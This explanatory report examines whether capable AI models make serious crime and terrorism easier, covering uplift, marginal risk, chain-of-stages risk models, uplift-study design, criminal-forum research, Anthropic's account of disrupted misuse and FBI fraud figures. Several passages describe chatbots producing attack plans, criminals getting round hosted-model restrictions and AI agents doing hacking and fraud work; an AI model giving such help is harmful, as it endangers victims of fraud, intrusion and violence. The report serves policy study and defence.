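# Does highly capable AI make serious crime easier, and which controls on dangerous technology fit it?

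## The claim that AI helps criminals, and the terms it uses

Criminal misuse of AI is the use of artificial intelligence to plan, commit or hide a crime. It ranges from scam emails and computer intrusion to terrorist attacks and weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Researchers warned about it years before chatbots were widely used, and police agencies, legislators and AI companies now do too. Some of them want states to treat the most powerful AI models roughly as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological materials, with licences, inspections and restricted access. Others accept the warning but doubt that such controls would work on software.

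### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim is that AI gives people who want to do something terrible the expertise they have so far lacked. The fullest statement of it is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. So far, only a small set of highly trained people have had the ability. He argues that they are unusually unlikely to have the motive, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. A model that can walk an average person through the work would break this link between skill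 and restraint.

A hypothetical example shows how much the risk depends on the link between ability and motive. Suppose that in a country of ten million, a thousand people could carry out a certain attack and a thousand would like to. If the two traits were independent, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1, and it would be lower still if skilled people were less inclined to violence than others. If everyone had the ability, the number would rise to a thousand without any change in people's motives.

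The thousand is an upper limit, because not everyone who wants to carry out an attack would do it. Amodei regards this as the best objection to his view. A process that takes months may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, and biological weapons may not appeal to them. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he replies that the motive need only appear once, and that ideologically driven terrorists have shown plenty of patience. He worries about interactive help over weeks or months, like technical support for a broken computer, and not only about facts that a person could look up. He fears biology most, but he extends the argument to any field where great destruction is possible and currently takes skill and discipline.

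The weak form of the claim is that AI makes existing crime faster, cheaper and more convincing. Europol, the European Union's police agency, holds something close to this view. Its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* describes fraudsters who use AI to tailor their approach to each victim, and criminals who need less time to launch an attack and less direct involvement in running it. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

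The weak and strong forms of the claim overlap more than their labels suggest. Europol also writes that AI lowers the barrier to entry. A barrier here is anything that stops a person who wants to commit a crime from carrying it out: missing knowledge, skill, material, money, helpers or safety from arrest. Both camps therefore expect some newcomers, but they disagree about how serious a crime the newcomers will manage. Helping a poor writer send a good scam email is far less serious than letting him do the work of a virologist. Alarming language can accompany the weak form too. In a letter of March 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that AI "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape", but its first example was cheap, tailored propaganda, which fits the weak form better.

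Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a position between these two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They agree that AI lets less-trained people do things that once took experts, and lets small groups do what once took large ones. But they expect the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers. Brian Fishman is more worried about such a rise in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026). Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run a firm that sells safety tools to AI companies, an interest he declares. He thinks "raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling", because many small groups able to strike precisely from a distance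 would change security even if none could kill on a vast scale.

### Whether AI helps, and what to do about it

Whether AI makes serious crime easier is a question of fact. A person can believe it does and still reject weapons-style controls, because the choice of controls depends on their drawbacks and feasibility.

Fishman thinks AI-enabled attacks are inevitable and likely within a few years, but he wants restrictions only on how people use models. He would not restrict how companies train them, because he considers falling behind rival states a greater danger than terrorist misuse. He wants Congress to state explicitly that deliberately adapting a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist organisation counts as material support. He would also harden likely targets against drones.

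Amodei takes the most alarming view of the facts, but he wants to start with transparency laws rather than licences. These laws would oblige the leading companies to disclose how they test and protect their models. Narrower rules would follow as the evidence firms up, and he thinks the time for them may be near for biological weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian expect much less from AI-equipped terrorists, but they still want companies to be under some obligation to guard against help with chemical and biological agents, with an independent body to test and audit them. On that point they ask for about as much as Amodei does, so a writer's level of alarm is a poor guide to the controls he favours.

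The regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons govern physical materials and equipment, but an AI model is a file, so those controls may be hard to apply to it. The same model may also help many people with legitimate work, and every restriction would burden them too.

### Terms

Much of the disagreement depends on what people compare AI with. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. For example, if 40 of 100 amateurs can mend a washing machine with a search engine, and 60 can when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a 50 per cent increase. It matters which figure is given, because a tripled chance of success could mean going from 20 per cent to 60 per cent, or from one in a million to three in a million. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,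 2026) defines an experiment that makes this comparison as an *uplift study*, in a glossary compiled with guidance from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing means already allow. If a street has three shops that sell kitchen knives, a fourth hardly changes the danger of a stabbing. Because marginal risk concerns harm rather than performance on a task, a large uplift on a task that no criminal wants to perform adds none. Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among the existing means. A developer can then truthfully put the marginal risk of its new model near zero because a rival's model is just as capable, although the two together may have made a crime much easier than it was before either came out.

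*Dual-use* means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. AI is an extreme case. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time. The strongest model that a leading company sells today is one, but it probably will not be in two years. Models also differ in where they run, whether or not they are at the frontier. A *hosted model*, such as ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch, limit or end its use. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. A student who saves such a model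 to a laptop can keep using it offline, without its maker knowing what for. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Open-weight models are also plentiful. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on a single download site in May 2026, most of them presumably nowhere near the frontier.

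A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. One example is a trained refusal, as when a chatbot declines to draft a blackmail letter. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as a filter that checks its answers or a ban on the account of a customer who keeps making such requests. These filters and bans require a provider between the model and the user, which a downloaded copy doesn't have.

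### Who the criminals are

"Criminals" covers people with very different needs, and AI can help them in different ways. In January 2024 the NCSC sorted hackers into three tiers by skill and resources. Highly capable states were at the top. The middle tier held less capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups, which have skill but are short of some resources. The lowest tier held opportunists, activists and cheap hackers-for-hire, who have a novice's skill. Adding terrorism and violence gives five types worth distinguishing.

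The strong form of the claim is mainly about novices, as is most of the worry about lone attackers. Novices have a motive but little else. Skilled criminals already know how to commit their crimes but lack time and workers, so AI is more useful to them for doing the work than for teaching them, though Amodei adds that it may also let experts do damage on a larger scale.

Organised groups divide the work among many people. Europol describes online fraud networks as efficient transnational industries, with their own logistics, technical staff and money-handling. They also buy and sell skills on a market known as crime-as-a-service, where a fraudster can, for example, pay someone else to steal cryptocurrency. Novices can buy these services too, so the fair comparison for a novice with a chatbot is often a novice with some money and a supplier.

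Terrorist groups want political effect, and Byman and Subrahmanian describe them as conservative about technology, because a new method that fails wastes scarce resources and can expose the network. Most also want to avoid killing their own supporters. Cults and people who simply hate society lack that restraint, so Byman and Subrahmanian consider them the bigger danger when it comes to mass-casualty weapons.

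State-backed hackers need the least help. The NCSC expects that only highly capable states will have the resources to build their own AI models for attacks, while everyone else adapts what is on the market. State and criminal activity still overlap, however. Europol finds that states use criminal networks as proxies for disruptive attacks, which makes them customers of the crime-as-a-service trade.

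### From 2018 to late 2026

Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors made both forms of the claim in a February 2018 report. The report grew out of a workshop held in Oxford the year before and covered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Their main example was spear phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages tailored to each victim. These messages work better than generic ones, but someone has to research each target, which limits how many an attacker can send. Automating the research would let attackers send more tailored messages, which is the weak form of the claim.

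"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also contains the strong form of the claim, in a scenario headed "Endowing low-skill individuals with previously high-skill attack capabilities". Brundage and colleagues were thinking more of self-aiming rifles and drones than of chatbots. They also suggested that AI might make attackers more willing to act by keeping them anonymous and far from their victims. On controls, they proposed studying whether researchers should assess risks before publishing, and whether access to some systems should be centrally licensed. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the 26 authors.

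For some years after that, most of the attention went to fakery. Science 2.0's *'Deepfakes' Are The Most Worrisome Form Of Artificial Intelligence For Terrorism* (2020) reported that experts ranked twenty ways AI could assist crime over the next fifteen years and put deepfakes, meaning fake audio or video of real people, at the top. Chatbots then shifted the debate to whether AI could give criminals dangerous knowledge. Amodei says that sceptics argued in 2023 that Google already offered everything a model could tell a would-be bioterrorist. Once that became hard to maintain, he says, they argued that models supplied theory but could not help with the whole process. By mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. This account comes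 from a party with a stake in the dispute, but Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Laboratory trials have since tested the matter directly.

Police and intelligence agencies meanwhile worried about more ordinary crime. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to increase the threat of ransomware, partly by helping unskilled hackers. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In March 2025 Europol warned that AI was turbocharging organised crime, as Fortune (2025) reported. When Amodei's essay came out in January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that he had been giving similar warnings for years.

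Terrorism took up more of the debate during 2026. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026) recounts that in September the research organisation FAR.AI brought UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts together in New York to discuss radicalisation and mass-casualty weapons. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable attack plans for its staff. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich (2026) discussed that finding alongside her interviews with former Boko Haram members, who told her that the group had been using AI for years.

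The strongest AI models were chatbots in 2023 but now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, alone or in teams. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. The estimate comes from METR's newest and hardest tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

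## What stops people committing serious crimes, and how AI could change it

An AI agent that can do a day's programming helps a criminal only if programming is what holds him back. AI may remove one barrier to crime and leave the others in place, so its effect depends on which barrier was stopping people.

### A crime as a chain of stages

Analysts make this precise by treating a crime as a chain of stages, all of which the attacker has to get through. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from three quantities: the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that a success causes. Expected harm is the product of the three. The chance of success is itself a product, because one failed stage is enough to stop the attack:

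*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the first stage, *p*₂ is the chance of getting through the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on. If *N* people try, the expected number of successes is *N* × *P*.

Suppose a crime has five stages, and attackers' chances of passing them are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The product is 0.01, so 100 attempts produce one success on average. If AI raises the second chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the same 100 attempts produce four. If there were also a sixth stage that attackers already passed 95 times in 100, perfect help with it would raise successes by only about 5 per cent. In general, help with a single stage can multiply successes by at most one divided by the present chance of passing it, so the stage attackers are least likely to pass offers the most room for improvement. Small gains at many stages also compound.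 Raising each of the original five chances by a fifth would give about 2.5 successes per 100 attempts.

AI can also change the other two quantities. It may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, or make each successful attempt more damaging. Anterola and colleagues add that if AI agents carry out attacks on their own, the number of attempts may depend on what the agents can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

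A model that divides a crime into stages is easy to misuse. Some stages can be passed by several routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. If two independent routes each work 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 51 per cent chance of passing the stage, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger.

Someone who is good at one stage also tends to be good at the next. Suppose half of those who try have a 0.9 chance of success at each of five stages, and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying these averages predicts about 3 successes in 100 attempts. The true figure is nearly 30, almost all of them from the skilled half. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the analyst does it separately for each kind of attacker, as Anterola and colleagues recommend for biological attacks.

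An attacker may also be able to retry a stage he fails. If his chance of success is one in five each time, five attempts give him a 67 per cent chance of passing, even if he learns nothing from his failures. Usually he does learn something, and he could learn faster by using a model to work out what went wrong. But a failure can also injure him, use up his money or alert the police.

Researchers can check their estimates for computer crime against records of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for such a check, so Anterola and colleagues treat the chances at each stage as structured expert opinion. For these attacks, the model is more useful for identifying where help would matter than for predicting how many will succeed.

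### Which barriers AI can lower

AI has the most direct effect when a would-be criminal lacks information or text. A model can explain a subject, put the steps of a plan in order, write and repair code, or rewrite clumsy English so that it reads like a message from a bank. People can use all of these services for legitimate or harmful purposes.

A shortage of labour may also prevent some serious crimes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that AI could give its users "significant weapons expertise and a large workforce". Much of the work that skilled criminals need done is dull. *Crime is boring* describes a cybercrime industry that depends on tedious maintenance, and workers who burn out and withdraw their services. An AI agent could do this kind of work without getting bored.

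AI helps less with physical obstacles, because it can describe a material but can't supply it. It also struggles to replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Anterola and colleagues consider lack of materials and tacit knowledge to be the obstacles that limit a biological attack. They judge that AI already helps nearly as much as it can with the early, informational work, so more help of that kind might barely change the chance of completing every step.

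They do not expect that protection to last, because laboratory automation could let people give instructions instead of doing the work by hand. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe AI systems that already plan routine experiments and direct the robots that perform them. An attacker would still need access to such equipment but would need less hands-on laboratory skill.

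A less obvious barrier is the difficulty of trusting accomplices. A criminal can't sue a partner who cheats him, and any partner may turn informer. Criminals nevertheless cooperate on a large scale. Lusthaus (2025) describes groups organised much like firms, including those behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. But AI may do work that would otherwise require a partner. This would remove a safeguard, since every person a plot needs might report it or refuse to take part.

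AI's effect on nerve and fear of arrest is harder to assess. A chatbot that agrees with everything might embolden a user who was wavering. But someone who plans a crime with a hosted model leaves a record that may lead to his arrest. He can avoid leaving that record by using an open-weight model.

### How a criminal method spreads

The chain model describes a single attempt at a crime, so it does not explain why some crimes grow into industries while others stay rare. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship and divide the life of a criminal business into six stages: preconditions that must exist before anyone can start, barriers to entry, paths to scale, bottlenecks that slow growth, defenders' efforts to stop the business, and eventually market saturation.

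Ransomware illustrates all six. It became a big business once companies depended on networked data and cryptocurrency gave victims a way to pay strangers. The barrier to entry was the need for malicious software that worked. Developers found a path to scale by renting out their software for a share of the ransom. Negotiating with victims and laundering the proceeds are bottlenecks. Defenders keep backups and pursue the gangs, and saturation sets in as the gangs compete for the same victims.

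A new tool may therefore lower a barrier that crime-as-a-service had already lowered. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, apply the six stages to AI and reach a similar conclusion about code. Most cybercriminals use ready-made scripts, which are older, simpler and often cheaper than anything they would build with a model. Many cybercrime businesses are limited by logistics (administration, customer management and getting the money out), so Hughes and colleagues expect automation to make more difference there than in programming.

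Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace the way people become hackers. Newcomers to underground forums want company and status as well as instruction, and learn much of what they know from one another. For these reasons, the researchers consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, and they found little disruption so far in the forum posts they examined. They also describe a hypothetical extreme case, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person runs a packaged, largely automated version of a whole criminal gang.

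All this is reassuring about crimes that are profitable only in volume, but much less so about mass murder. Someone planning a single attack doesn't need customers or a way to scale up, so a saturated market won't stop him.

### What makes a technology attractive to terrorists

Terrorists also choose among tools, and seldom pick the most advanced. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman argue in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* that governments should reduce opportunities for attacks by protecting targets and controlling tools and weapons. Their criteria for an attractive weapon spell MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin similarly expects violent groups to favour technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable,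 effective, multipurpose, mature, commercially available and easy to customise. Nobody has tested either list against data, but both fit the long popularity of knives, guns and vehicles.

A chatbot does well on many of these points. It is cheap and simple, it has countless innocent uses, and owning one arouses no suspicion. It does worse on reliability, because a novice may not notice when an answer is wrong. A chatbot is also not itself destructive, so a terrorist must also judge the weapon it would help him with.

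Biological weapons do badly on that second test because they are complicated, unreliable and dangerous to the people who make them. AI might make them less complicated, but a cautious group would still prefer a gun unless AI improved several of these qualities. A knife is so simple that AI can do almost nothing to make it easier to use. AI could help more with weapons that people can buy but find hard to use well, such as drones. The criteria are least useful for predicting what cults and others who want mass death for its own sake will do, since they may accept an unreliable weapon if it could kill enough people.

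### Novices and experts

Uplift can let novices do what once took training (raising the floor) or let experts do what nobody could do before (raising the ceiling). AI companies' safety policies distinguish the two. Anterola and colleagues find that the lower danger level in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies concerns people with basic technical training who seek known weapons, while the upper level concerns experts and more dangerous, novel weapons. Many tests examine only novices, so it is hard to tell how close a model is to the upper level.

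AI's help to experts may matter more than its help to beginners. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit sooner. If companies wait to act until a beginner succeeds in a trial, more skilled people may already have been benefiting for months or years. Past cases also support this argument. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological and chemical weapons, had members with graduate degrees in the relevant sciences. US investigators blamed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 on a senior government biodefence researcher.

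Novices far outnumber specialists, so an AI model that helps novices could lead to more successful attacks than one that helps specialists, but only if it greatly raises the novices' chance of success. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a certain attack. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 specialists would try. If specialists succeed one time in ten, they have 0.01 expected successes, and a model that triples their chance adds 0.02. If the same model raises the novices' chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, it adds about 0.1, five times as much. If it only doubles the novices' chance to two in a million, it adds 0.0001.

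So the number of novices matters only once they have a realistic chance of getting through every stage. Until then, most of the danger comes from people with training, and any extra harm a skilled attacker could do would add to their share. *GovAI's Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from an AI governance research centre, makes a related calculation. It uses the results of capability tests to estimate how many science graduates AI would make capable of a dangerous task, then uses that number to estimate the risk.

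However, experts differ in how much they could gain from AI. Specialists in exactly the right field already pass the knowledge stages most of the time. Conscience, fear or a lack of materials is more likely to stop them, and AI helps least with those. Chan and colleagues expect such specialists to gain speed and breadth more than new competence. They think that people with university-level biology may benefit more than novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. States would gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter in absolute terms because they have the staff, data and equipment to use it. Insiders are a separate problem because they can bypass checks that would stop outsiders.

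The pattern may also vary from one crime to another. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built chain models of nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage each added to the risk in some scenarios, but none was the main source overall. These results rest on the judgement of nine human experts for one scenario and of language models playing the part of experts for the others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

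The strongest argument for expert uplift is that people with some relevant training should show the effect first, so testing them is the best way to get an early warning. That is a poor reason to stop testing novices, because a modest-looking improvement among them could eventually bring in the most new attackers.

### How to measure uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that an uplift study compare three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, people who also have the AI model, and the model working alone. Comparing the last two shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. This comparison has become more important now that models work as agents.

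Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, *U*, performance with AI divided by performance without it. A value of 1 means AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI but some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But the ratio would also be infinite if none of 50 people succeeded without AI and only one of 50 succeeded with it, which would be weak evidence of a new ability.

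Trials need many participants when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. If 5 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 75 people in each group to detect a fivefold improvement, and more than 700 to detect a doubling, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A trial with 150 participants could therefore miss a doubling of the success rate, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not mean that the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues would require anyone who claims safety to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

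*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis tests for such studies, arguing that people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. It recommends recording the number and kind of mistakes at each step. The chain model suggests combining these records with a test of the whole sequence. The records show whether AI helped at the weakest step, but only the full test can show whether gains at separate steps lead to more finished work.

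A good study also allows for the possibility that AI makes people perform worse, for instance by confidently misleading beginners. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement.

Whether a model is judged to make serious crime easier can depend on what it is compared with. OpenAI's policy, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline excludes earlier chatbots. Companies must also say how much extra help, or "uplift", is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting its limit at "material uplift" without defining the term.

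Trials of experts are harder to run than trials of novices. METR points out that experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One remedy is to have each expert do one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half starting with AI. Trials of any kind are also slow compared with the release of new models. Companies released four frontier models while METR's author was helping to run a single laboratory study.

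Companies more often publish two quicker measures, refusal rates and red-teaming results, but neither measures uplift. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, which doesn't show how useful its answers are. A very capable model may give substantial uplift by answering one harmful request in 100, while a weak model that answers all of them may give none. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises usually end when harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a web search.

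A benchmark score measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions, with no user or comparison group. METR reports that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet a trial that summer found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The trial may have understated the danger, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well. Low benchmark scores were more informative than high ones, because companies could cite them to help rule out a serious risk while models did worse than experts, but leading models have now passed the experts on most of those tests.

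## Evidence from fraud and computer crime

AI's effect on crime should appear in fraud and hacking sooner than in terrorism. Fraud and hacking are common and happen largely on computers, and criminals can experiment because they have little to lose if an attempt fails. Researchers have studied these experiments by reading the forums where criminals talk to one another and by examining the accounts of people who used AI models for crime. The two methods have produced noticeably different findings.

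### What the forums show

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. That number overstates how much criminals were discussing AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post brought in a whole thread. When the researchers used software to sort the threads by subject, no AI subject drew more than 100 threads in a month.

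The researchers read 3,203 of the threads themselves. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the range of subjects, and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted programming. The threads the model picked were longer and more obviously relevant, but the researchers found that relying on these alone would have been badly misleading, because the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

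Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. The more dramatic is the "Stand-Alone Complex", the one-person gang described earlier. The milder is "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means programming by telling an AI model in ordinary language what you want. In that future, more beginners take up cybercrime and skilled people save some time, but criminal businesses keep their present structure. The beginners also flood the market with shoddy tools that they don't understand.

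The researchers concluded that even the milder future may exaggerate what had happened by the end of 2025. Until late 2024, sellers on most big forums advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime. Many users asked for free access, but hardly any described a success. People who said they had developed one of these products eventually conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Ordinary coding assistants were more useful, but mainly to people who could already program, and who often used them for legal jobs or hobbies. Several of these programmers warned that a user who can't read code won't know which part has broken.

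AI made more difference to schemes that already depended on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising money, to run social media bots, and to run romance scams on more victims at once. Some of these schemes bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, so cheap text matters more to them than technical skill. AI also hurt some of these schemes. Spam sites lost visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to AI companions instead. One forum member advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that and charge more.

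Safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, users complained that ways around the restrictions on leading hosted models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some moved to downloaded models, which were slower and less capable. A determined individual could still get past the restrictions, but a business needs a method that keeps working. Hughes and colleagues think the added cost and trouble stopped many schemes from growing.

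Much of the researchers' case rests on finding no one selling AI agents to run a criminal's servers or move his money. Forum members sell guides and services for almost everything, so a real breakthrough should have produced a market of its own. This argument is reasonable for the open forums but weaker for professional groups, which mostly avoid them. Anyone with a profitable new method also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

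### What an AI company sees

AI companies can observe some activity that doesn't appear on the forums. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

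The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score adds its factors instead of multiplying them as the chain model does, so someone who writes a working malicious program but never uses it can still score highly. They chose this method to identify which users deserved attention, and they say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

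About 69 per cent of the 832 users wanted help preparing attack tools, and only 54 used the model to move through a network after breaking in, so most of the work was preparatory. In the second half of the year, however, more users with low or moderate skill began asking for help with live operations. Users' technical skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is consistent with AI letting less skilled people do more dangerous things, but the study can't show what they could have done without it.

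Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the much stronger claim that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The cases are large. An operator whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and obtained student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider.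 In another breach, they gained access to the data of roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier.

Smaller operations also reached many targets. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. He then published a site where anyone could search for people affiliated with the political movement he opposed. A Russian-speaking criminal who had been seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

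The main fraud case involved a Chinese app studio that had more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. Sending that many messages by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours every day.

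This is good evidence that AI can replace labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill. Anthropic attributes the Chinese hacking operation to a group that included two computing students, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed it to two undergraduates alone. One operator had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed for a hacking job. These people had relevant training and did the work of a bigger team. None of the hacking operations relied on a wholly new kind of attack, and humans still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole.

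### Why the findings differ

Forum studies and company case reports can both be accurate yet give different pictures of how AI affects crime. If AI made ten criminals in 10,000 far more dangerous and did nothing for the rest, a researcher who read a few thousand forum threads could easily miss all ten, while a company that published its most striking cases might describe only them. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", and Hughes and colleagues warn that open forums show little of the larger and more secretive groups.

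The forum study also covers an earlier period. Its sample ends on 10 December 2025, about when the September report's coverage begins. AI agents improved a great deal in the months that followed, and in several of the 2026 operations they did routine work that forum members had hardly discussed giving them. Hughes and colleagues allowed that 2026 might bring a major change, so the later cases don't refute the forum study and look like early signs of that change.

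Where the periods do overlap, the sources measure different things, since account records show what people asked for and forum posts show what people were willing to tell each other about the results. Of the 832 banned users, 560 sought help with malicious software, yet the forum researchers found no credible account of AI meaningfully improving such software. Both findings can be true if most of those requests saved a little time or came to nothing.

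Hughes and colleagues also distrust industry reports, because security companies gain when a small experiment looks like a major trend. They cite a critic of an earlier Anthropic report on AI-assisted spying, who argued that such operations often fail. Anthropic's interest is less clear, because its reports make it look vigilant but also publicise crimes committed with its product.

Neither side has a comparison group, so neither measures uplift. Anthropic's claim that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is its investigators' judgement. An uplift study of novices on practice systems would be a better test. Hughes and colleagues cite a trial in which software developers doing legitimate work in early 2025 expected AI to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with it. Coding agents have improved too much since then for that figure to apply to 2026. The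 trial is still relevant because it shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, and much of the forum evidence consists of such judgements.

### Counting AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 22,364 of them in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. They made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

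A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. The count could therefore include a victim who wrongly suspects a cloned voice and, presumably, someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by hand. But victims who never realise that a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention it, and the FBI thinks many investment victims are in this position. The true figure could be well above or below $893 million.

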